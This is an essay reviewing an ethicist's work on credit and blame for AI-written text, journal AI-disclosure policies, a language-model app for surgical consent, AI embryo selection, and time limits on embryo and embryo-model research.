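Suppose Robin types a short prompt into a chatbot, skims the resulting blog post and publishes it. The post is full of useful information and helps many people. Now suppose the same prompt and quick skim produce a post full of falsehoods, which harms many people. On traditional theories of blame, recklessness or negligence is enough to make Robin responsible for the harm, even if it was unintended. Credit for a good result requires effort, talent or some sacrifice, and Robin has shown hardly any. Robin can therefore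 deserve a good deal of blame for the bad post but very little credit for the good one, despite behaving identically in both cases.

In their comment, Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued that if employees come to supervise models that write what the employees used to write, they will still answer for the errors, but many of the good results will no longer count as anybody's achievement. They call these "achievement gaps". The asymmetry is older than AI, since a student who copies a friend's notes without reading them is in the same position as Robin, but language models will put people in that position more often.

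Some members of the group, not including Koplin, later tested whether the public agrees. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues gave 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore a version of Robin's story. Robin wrote the post by hand using information from the internet, with a standard model such as ChatGPT, or with a personalised model trained on Robin's own earlier writing. Each participant read about either a helpful or a harmful post and rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points AI use added or took away compared with writing by hand. Bold figures are statistically significant. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the by-hand condition there.

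| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | **−18.5** | −4.2 | **+11.4** | **+13.2** |
| United States | **−24.7** | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | **−11.8** | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Participants in every country gave Robin more blame for harm than credit for benefit. But they did so even when Robin used no AI, and the researchers warn that the two scales may not be comparable. The better evidence for the asymmetry is that using a standard model reduced Robin's credit in all three countries but didn't reduce the blame in any of them. British participants blamed Robin more when Robin used AI, which nobody had predicted.

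The results for the personalised model complicate the theory, because Robin did no extra work on the day but earned about as much credit as for writing by hand. Some participants said the model drew on Robin's own past work, so they seem to have counted effort from years before. That is generous, because a model can copy an author's style without using any of the author's thinking in the new argument. The study measured only what people are inclined to say about a blog post, so it can't establish what Robin deserves.

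### What plagiarism does to knowledge

Koplin's own argument about research papers appeared in 2023 as "Plagiarism, Academic Ethics, and the Utilization of Generative AI in Academic Writing", in the *International Journal of Applied Philosophy*. Koplin also summarised it in slides for researchers, *Generative AI & Academic Research*. The argument does not start from credit. Many people approach the use of AI-generated text by analogy with replication plagiarism, which means presenting another author's existing text or ideas as one's own. The analogy supports arguments on both sides, because someone who pastes in a chatbot's output does not deserve credit for it but has not taken it from any real author either.

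Drawing on the philosopher James S. Taylor, Koplin took the main goal of academic work to be producing useful knowledge, and proposed judging publication practices by whether they serve that goal. Plagiarism occasionally does, by bringing a lost idea to light, but more often it hinders the goal. A stolen idea reaches readers without other scholars' criticisms of it or the rest of the original author's work, and the wrong person gains influence and prestige. Koplin thought AI text did not raise these problems. Careful use could even add to useful knowledge by suggesting new ideas, saving time and making papers clearer, and Koplin was willing to let a model produce whole arguments.

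Koplin did object to using AI carelessly, whether by accepting a model's output without questioning it, scattering AI-supplied citations through a paper, or summarising work one has not read. These practices put errors into the scholarly record, where later researchers rely on them. Koplin's students had used ChatGPT to summarise papers and got the details completely wrong, and the American lawyer Steven Schwartz had cited six court cases that did not exist.

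In the slides, Koplin doubted that such problems were unique to AI or needed an AI-specific solution. In 2026 the Prindle Institute discussed a published commentary in medical ethics with several false citations that apparently no reviewer, editor or reader had noticed. A journal that checked every reference would catch false citations whether a person or an AI had written the paper, but a ban on AI would not stop people from inventing sources.

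The claim about prestige is weaker. If a model writes most of a philosopher's papers, the philosopher may get a post or grant that should have gone to a better philosopher. Nobody's text has been stolen, but universities are still giving money and influence to the wrong person, which was one of Koplin's reasons for thinking plagiarism is bad.

### Ideas that lose their author

A paper Koplin co-wrote raises a problem for his other claim, that AI text has no real author. *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) imagines a scholar who asks ChatGPT for help with a paragraph and gets one that closely follows an obscure 1975 article by a certain Smith. The scholar has never heard of Smith and so does not cite her. Koplin and his three co-authors do not call this plagiarism in the ordinary sense, since the scholar acted in good faith, but they argue that Smith may still have been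 wronged.

They compare the case to cryptomnesia, in which people mistake something they once read for their own idea. This can involve two separate wrongs, because one person gets undeserved credit and another is denied credit they deserve. Disclosing the use of ChatGPT deals with the scholar's undeserved credit but does nothing for Smith. A colleague who had forgotten reading Smith could cause the same problem in conversation, but would share the blame. A model can't be blamed, so nobody bears that share of the responsibility, even though Smith still loses credit.

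The paper also returns to the point about lost context. Perhaps a critic found an error in Smith's article in 1978 and someone else repaired the argument in 1981. A scholar who gets the idea from a chatbot knows about neither, and has to redo the work or repeat the mistake. In his slides, Koplin had attributed this harm to plagiarism and thought it was absent from AI text. The 2025 paper in effect revises that view, though it doesn't say so.

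How much it revises depends on how models get their ideas. If the scholar uploaded Smith's article and forgot to cite it, the scholar was careless. If the model found the article through a search, the source can at least be traced. An idea that comes from training alone is the hard case because, as Earp and colleagues admit, a single obscure article has little influence on a model, and the output might have been the same if Smith had never written it. This makes it very hard to show that any particular Smith was wronged, although the loss of context is real either way. They suggest that scholars search the literature for close matches before publishing, which is sensible and would also catch coincidental matches.

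Julian Savulescu, a frequent co-author of Koplin's, and Udo Schuklenk went further in *Forget Plagiarism*, a 2025 editorial in the journal *Bioethics* that calls plagiarism a "functionally obsolete" concept. A thief can now run a stolen text through language models until no software recognises it, and in one experiment, repeated paraphrasing by ChatGPT defeated every AI detector tested. Savulescu and Schuklenk would instead ask how original a paper is, what the human author contributed, and how useful the resulting knowledge is. They agree with Koplin that knowledge is the primary goal of research, and add that using AI might be morally required if it produces more knowledge.

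Their argument is flawed because a wrong does not become obsolete when it becomes hard to prove. Their replacement depends on authors' honesty, just as disclosure does. They say that demanding unenforceable disclosure achieves little, but they ask authors for detailed statements of originality and contribution because cheats would at least have to lie more elaborately. The three questions don't help Smith either, since Smith's ideas could be in a paper that looks original and is very useful.

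### Should authors have to say they used AI?

In 2023, Koplin took two positions on disclosure that are hard to reconcile. In the joint comment, he and his thirteen co-authors argued that publishers should require authors to state whether, how and why they used a language model, and to attach their prompts and the resulting text. Authors would not need to mention help with a title or with shortening a few sentences. The fourteen followed their own rule by submitting an appendix about a brainstorming document they had made with ChatGPT. In his slides, however, Koplin advised that journals should not prohibit uses that promote the goals of academia "nor, ideally," discourage them through disclosure requirements.

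The word "ideally" leaves some room. The conflict arises because disclosure has a downside for authors. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, argues that journals increasingly require authors to report AI help while the profession thinks less of those who do, especially when the help was substantial, which gives authors a reason to keep quiet. The experiment with Robin also suggests that disclosure lowers readers' opinion of an author, at least among lay readers.

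Whether the two views can be reconciled depends on what disclosure is for. One of the two reasons the joint comment gives is that people who check a text need to know when to take extra care. Telling the editors and reviewers is enough for that. The Open Library of Humanities' *OLH Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* does not require its journals to publish an AI statement with every article. A journal could combine that approach with a confidential declaration, which would give authors much less reason to avoid good uses of AI.

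The comment's other reason is that humans who put in little effort deserve less credit, and readers can't adjust the credit unless they know. A rule meant to lower such authors' credit is bound to discourage some of them. If one of them would otherwise have written a useful paper with a model's help, Koplin counts that as a loss in his slides. A confidential declaration does not remove this part of the conflict. To settle it, Koplin would have to say how much fair credit matters compared with useful knowledge.

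By 2025 Koplin and two of his co-authors on the comment had changed their minds, at least about attachments. *The Provenance Problem* warns that publishing every exchange with a model would make scholars work less freely, could expose private information and might mean hundreds of prompts for a single day's work. It still favours a short statement of how authors used AI. This is a reasonable compromise, since it gives readers most of the warning with far fewer drawbacks.

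### Journal and classroom rules in 2026

Maximilian Noichl of Utrecht University estimated that 12 percent of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, as reported in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026). The estimate is rough because it depends on the detection software and the rate of false alarms one accepts.

Editors have mostly chosen stricter rules than Koplin recommended. The *American Journal of Political Science* requires authors to disclose any AI tool they used in the research or writing, both in the manuscript and in a questionnaire (Reiter and Berinsky 2026, *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*). Under the August 2026 version of the policy, the journal can reject a paper for nondisclosure alone. *Ethics* also requires disclosure and treats some copying from a model as plagiarism. A reader quoted in Daily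 Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* at first thought the plagiarism rule covered every pasted sentence, even when a model had only cut the author's own rough paragraph from twelve sentences to four.

*Philosophy & Public Affairs* most directly challenges Koplin's argument. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, recounts that the journal knowingly published Goldstein's article to provoke debate about what scholarship is. Later that month, it banned AI-authored content. According to its new policy, quoted in Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and there are many other ways to share knowledge but few to identify talent.

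Koplin could answer that finding talented researchers matters because they go on to produce useful knowledge. This keeps useful knowledge as the single goal but weakens the conclusion Koplin drew from it. If universities use journals to help decide whom to hire, an article that hides who did the thinking damages future research, even if every sentence in it is true.

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* disputes the goal itself. Its October 2026 policy (BJPS 2026) rests on a view of philosophy as something done "by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding and not only at truths. The journal also calls its policy precautionary, assuming that too much restriction is less risky than too little. Koplin had argued that precaution about gene editing must include weighing the risks of holding back, and a strict journal does risk turning away good work. But the journal can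 relax its rules later, and authors can publish elsewhere in the meantime, so caution does much less harm here than in medicine.

A conference does not have to ban AI to require that authors understand their papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors and reviewers use AI. Its programme committee says in "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies" (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. This is closer to Koplin's approach than any of the journal policies, because it addresses the harm without banning the tool. However, authors can rehearse their explanations, and someone has to watch the videos.

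Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that an expert's decision to write something is evidence that the view deserves readers' time, even if a model could have produced the same words. That is a good reason to want to know who wrote a paper before choosing to read it, but it has less force once reviewers have read the paper and found it good. The Marc Sanders Foundation, which awards philosophy prizes, is trying the opposite approach with a one-time prize for 2027 that permits AI help. Entrants must remove any sign of whether they used it (Weinberg, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*, 2026), so the judges will have only the essay to assess.

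Koplin always wanted different rules for students. A student essay is meant to show what the student knows and to give practice in thinking, and having a chatbot write it defeats both purposes, even if the essay is excellent. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use* that the philosophy department at Trinity College in Connecticut voted unanimously in 2026 to forbid AI in its courses, for much the same reasons. The ban includes brainstorming, summarising readings and compiling a bibliography, so it is much stricter than the 2022 post, which was open to AI as a writing assistant. The department will have trouble enforcing the ban outside the exam room.

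Doctoral work fits neither of Koplin's categories neatly, because a dissertation must both train its author and add to knowledge. *Pitt HPS's AI Policy* (Weinberg, 2026) reproduces rules for doctoral work that the University of Pittsburgh's department of history and philosophy of science drafted in November 2026. The draft has separate requirements on responsibility, transparency, intelligibility and writing. It also cites the university's integrity code, which forbids students to present as their own the ideas or words of "another person, service, or technology" without acknowledgment. Unlike Koplin's account of plagiarism, the code thus treats a chatbot's words like a person's. The practical result for a doctoral student is nearly the same, since Koplin too would object to a dissertation whose author had not done the thinking.

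## AI in medical consent and embryo selection, and the limits of embryo research, 2022 to 2026

At Monash, Koplin has also worked on AI in hospitals and fertility clinics, and on how long scientists may grow human embryos in the laboratory. Much of this work is about whether a machine can take over part of a doctor's job when nobody can hold it responsible.

### Handing surgical consent to a language model

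A patient usually has two conversations before an operation. In the first, the patient discusses the options with the surgeon and decides in principle to go ahead. The second covers the details and risks of the procedure and ends with a signature. Surgeons often leave it to a junior doctor, who is qualified but still training. In *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023), Koplin and his co-authors ask whether a language model could handle the second conversation instead.

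The present arrangement often works badly. In one survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90 percent had taken consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. In another, 57 percent of Irish surgical interns said no senior colleague had ever formally explained the procedure to them, and 73 percent had never taken consent under supervision. The consent conversation often happens on the morning of surgery, which leaves the patient little time to think.

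The article describes a hypothetical patient, Jane, a mother of three who has chosen sterilisation. Weeks before the operation, she gets a link to an app, Consent-GPT, which explains the procedure and answers her questions at any time. A transcript goes to Jane and her surgeon, who briefly confirms her consent on the day of the operation. In a mock conversation, Jane says she has doubts but doesn't want to upset her partner. The app tells her the decision is hers, and suggests talking to her partner and perhaps to a doctor or counsellor.

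That is sensible advice, but Jane may be agreeing under pressure, and Allen and colleagues leave it to the surgeon to resolve doubts about whether consent is voluntary. A junior doctor who heard her say this could fetch the surgeon. In the printed exchange, the app leaves it to Jane to contact her surgeon, who would otherwise find out only by reading the transcript.

Allen and colleagues consider five concerns, beginning with accuracy. Language models make up information, so they want formal tests of the app's medical accuracy before any clinic uses it. They add that a transcript lets others check what the patient was told, which is rarely possible after a bedside conversation. This is an advantage, but false statements are easier to spot in a transcript than omissions. For example, the mock app's opening list of risks doesn't mention pain after the operation, and Jane later complains of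 this pain.

Privacy and "click-through" consent look easier to handle. Hospitals could protect the transcripts as they do other electronic records. Patients might scroll straight to the signature, as people do with terms of use, but the app could give short answers and ask follow-up questions to check that they are paying attention. Little is known about whether this would work with real patients.

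Responsibility is a harder problem. The surgeon would remain responsible, as now, and developers would share liability for a faulty system. But a model can't reliably recognise the limits of its knowledge and ask for help, as a junior doctor can, and it can't be held accountable for its mistakes, so someone has to check what it told the patient. A surgeon who reads every transcript closely may save little time, but glancing at them would mean vouching for conversations nobody has read. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to measure how long the review takes. They cite a chatbot that completed consent eleven days faster than people did, but it was for genomic research, not surgery.

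Allen and colleagues accept the app's use only if the patient is a competent adult who uses it voluntarily and on a clinician's advice, and if any concern it cannot settle goes to the surgeon. The law must also allow surgeons to delegate. In *Shinal v Toms*, Pennsylvania's supreme court found a patient's consent invalid because the neurosurgeon had not personally given her enough information. Where these conditions hold, Allen and colleagues think the app would probably be better than a junior doctor, and that doctors might even be obliged to use it if the evidence confirmed this.

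This is a rather low standard. If junior doctors take consent badly because nobody trains or supervises them, hospitals could train and supervise them, and hold the conversation a week earlier. The app also needs to do better than consent improved in these ways.

### Trust and the two surveys

According to the article, it is unclear whether patients would accept the app, but consistent information might strengthen their trust over time. Sassi, Hahn and colleagues (2024) replied in the same journal, in *Beyond algorithmic trust*, that this underestimates the interpersonal side of trust. A patient may trust a doctor for noticing that she was frightened, and a complete list of risks cannot replace that.

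*Consent-GPT*, a research poster by Allen, Wilkinson and colleagues that also lists Koplin, reports one of two surveys that bear on the dispute. The researchers randomly assigned 269 people online to read about a patient who consented through either a junior doctor or the app. When the patient consented through the junior doctor, 95.6 percent of participants judged the consent valid, compared with 80.6 percent for the app.

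Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues ran a larger study without Koplin, *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025). They gave 376 people in the United Kingdom a story about Robin, who needs gallbladder surgery. Everyone read the same consent conversation, written by GPT-4, but a third thought Robin was talking to the surgeon, a third to a junior doctor and a third to an app called Consent-GPT. The conversations with doctors lasted ten minutes on the morning of surgery, while the app was available for two weeks. Participants then imagined that a known complication had occurred, and rated from 0 to 100 whether Robin would be justified in suing the hospital.

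| Who sought consent | Judged consent valid | Would be satisfied with the process | Median support for suing, risk mentioned | Median support for suing, risk not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% | 10 | 75 |
| Junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% | 10 | 71 |
| Consent-GPT | 87.6% | 59.5% | 20 | 81 |

Most people accepted consent obtained through the app as valid, but far fewer would have been happy with it. Since the words were identical and the app gave Robin more time, this supports Sassi and colleagues. One participant thought a doctor in the room might have picked up on body language and prompted more questions. Omissions also matter, because whether anyone had mentioned the risk affected the figures on suing much more than who was supposed to mention it.

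The survey can't show whether patients would be better informed, because everyone read the same fixed text. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a 2026 systematic review, offers some evidence from real patients. It describes a randomised trial in which people about to have coronary angiography, a heart scan, could ask GPT-3 questions. They understood the risks better than patients who had the usual talk with a doctor, and were about as satisfied. This fits Allen and colleagues' recommendation to combine AI with human contact.

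A developer could also try to close the gap by making the app sound warmer. *Large language models for surgical informed consent* warns that simulated empathy raises its own problems for patients' autonomy and trust. A patient who feels the app cares about her may be less likely to question what it tells her.

### Choosing embryos with AI

From December 2022 to December 2023, Koplin worked on a Monash project, led by Molly Johnston, on machine learning for embryo selection. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic may create several embryos and has to choose which to transfer to the womb. A cycle costs roughly $8,000 to $15,000 in the United States, and failure is often distressing, so a better choice would matter a lot to patients.

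*Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* (Koplin, Johnston and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in the February 2025 issue of *Human Reproduction*, reviews the ethical issues raised by AI that analyses time-lapse images or videos of embryos. The AI predicts an embryo's quality from its form and the timing of its development. Unlike a language model, it doesn't write anything or talk to patients. A doctor can read Consent-GPT's explanation and spot a false sentence, but can't tell from an embryo score alone whether it is wrong.

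The review gives little weight to the charge that using AI to select embryos dehumanises reproduction. The software assesses embryos, not patients, and embryologists already choose embryos by how they look under the microscope. Judging an adult by appearance would be insulting, but there is hardly any other way to choose an embryo.

Bias is a more serious problem. A tool may work less well for ethnic groups that are poorly represented in its training data. More data would help but may not exist, and some methods of equalising performance only make the tool worse for everyone else. The tool might also favour embryos of one sex, or embryos with a disease trait that is associated with successful implantation. Embryologists have biases too, depending on where they trained. But a clinic's patients might see several embryologists, whereas one popular tool could repeat the same mistake in many clinics.

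In the review, Koplin and colleagues question whether embryologists should be held responsible for decisions when clinics keep them in charge and treat the AI as an aid. People tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, and if the AI is consistently better than the embryologist, the embryologist arguably ought to follow it. They call it "perverse" to blame people for decisions on which they have a moral obligation to defer.

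This is a difficulty for the Consent-GPT article, which says doctors might one day be obliged to use the app but still holds the surgeon responsible for the result. The difference between the two cases partly resolves it, since a surgeon can compare a transcript with the known risks of an operation, while an embryologist often can't tell why a program preferred one embryo. Holding someone responsible makes sense if they have a real chance to catch the error. For embryo scores, responsibility may belong more with whoever tested the tool and decided to buy it.

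It can also be unclear whom a mistake harms. Suppose a tool wrongly predicts that an embryo has the normal number of chromosomes, and a child is born with a chromosomal condition. A correct prediction would have led to a different child, so it is hard to say that the mistake harmed this child if its life is worth living. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The mistake can still leave the parents worse off, which is enough for it to matter.

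The philosopher Alex John London argues that when clinics choose AI tools, accuracy matters more than whether people can follow the tool's reasoning, since doctors prescribe lithium without knowing how it works. This comparison is only as strong as the evidence that the AI tool helps patients. The review assumes that the tools are accurate and useful, but notes that more research may be needed to establish this. It favors a transparent tool wherever one performs about as well as an opaque one.

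Patients may also object to AI in principle, and Koplin and colleagues see no good reason to overrule them, just as doctors respect a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection*, agrees that couples should know what part AI plays. But a right to refuse is of little use if nobody at the clinic can assess embryos by eye, and embryologists who rely on AI may lose that skill. To keep the option open, clinics would have to pay for staff and practice that the software was supposed to make unnecessary.

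The cost of AI embryo selection tools also raises a question of fairness. If the tools improve the chance of a baby, there is a case for public funding. If they don't, clinics that charge extra for them are exploiting hopeful patients.

A 2025 comment by Koplin, Ong and others, listed by Monash University, proposes using AI "digital life models" to help people reflect on genetic decisions. In 2026 Koplin contributed to a submission arguing that when a woman donates eggs she had frozen, the cost of freezing them is not a reasonable expense to reimburse.

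### From 14 days to 28

Fertility clinics also supply embryos for research, and British law forbids research on embryos beyond 14 days of development. Devaney (2025) recounts in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research* that the Warnock Report proposed this limit in 1984. It became law in 1990. Mary Warnock admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary but wanted a clear one because "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). Another reason for the limit was that the central nervous system starts to develop only after this stage, as Genetic Literacy Project's *It’s time to extend the limit on human embryo research* (2021) explains.

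For decades the limit hardly mattered because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long, but scientists may now be able to. Scientific American reported that in May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research stopped recommending the limit and advised case-by-case review instead.

In July 2025, Koplin and seventeen others proposed a 28-day limit on embryo research in *Nature*. *Weekly reads*, a stem cell researcher's blog post, quotes their main reasons. Much of the body plan forms between the second and fourth weeks, so studying embryos in that period might help explain infertility and disease. The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes at about 28 days, giving inspectors a visible stopping point. After that, donated tissue from abortions is much easier to get, and many organs develop independently enough for scientists to study them without a whole embryo.

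The last reason is the strongest because it explains both why research should continue past 14 days and why it should stop at 28. But the proposal gives up the old biological reason for the limit, since the nervous system is already forming by the time the neural tube closes. According to the blog post, a heartbeat would probably also appear around day 20 or 21, which could provoke a political backlash against embryo research in general.

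Britain may go slightly further. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, recommended a 30-day limit. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor objects that scientists asked for an extension only once the limit began to restrict them. She adds that the benefits are speculative and promised by the people who stand to gain most, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated.

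This is the main objection to any extension, and it is a good reason to discount talk of cures. It has less force against the modest claim that scientists can't understand the third and fourth weeks without observing them. But a limit that moves whenever technology catches up with it does little to restrain research, so supporters need to say what would stop them from asking for 56 days next.

### Limits for embryo models

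Soon afterwards, Koplin and 24 co-authors did propose a 56-day limit, but for embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells that imitate parts of early human development without being embryos. Their paper in *Cell*, *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (De Los Angeles, Bayne and colleagues, 2026), starts from the principle that no such model should ever become sentient, meaning able to experience things such as pain. The first tier ends when the neural tube closes, or when the model has both limb buds and a set number of somites, the blocks of tissue that later form vertebrae and muscle. This corresponds to about day 28. The second tier, with stricter oversight, runs to the equivalent of day 56, which they say is well before the earliest point at which anyone seriously debates sentience.

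The physical signs are useful because counting days is difficult for something that was never fertilised, but they may miss some cases. A model that grew brain tissue but no limbs or proper neural tube might never reach the first tier's limit, so a committee would have to rely on the principle itself.

The main objection is that sentience is the wrong test. A reader commenting under *Weekly reads* (2026) argues that nobody would limit this research unless the models were already human beings. That doesn't follow, since laboratories also limit what they do to mice. The reader also defines a human being as a human genome inside a human egg, but that definition wouldn't cover a model grown from stem cells without an egg.

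A better version of the objection starts from Koplin's own 2022 argument that a being's potential can matter morally. A 28-day embryo feels nothing, but in a womb it could become a person, and a good enough embryo model might one day have the same potential. Koplin could answer that potential matters only once a being has experiences, which would protect infants but not embryos. That answer is plausible but needs an argument, and many people who object to embryo research would reject it.

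Some scientists may find the framework too strict. The same blog post notes that Renewal Bio, a company founded on Jacob Hanna's work, hopes to use lab-grown models to supply cells for patients, and that an eight-week cap could make some treatments difficult or impossible. Hanna co-wrote the 28-day proposal but not the framework. Others want a different kind of oversight. MPI-CBG's *Embryo model ethics beyond box-checking* describes a plan for "embedded ethics", in which ethicists, lawyers and scientists keep discussing the research as it develops. This approach would work better for unforeseen models, but a fixed limit is easier for outsiders to check.
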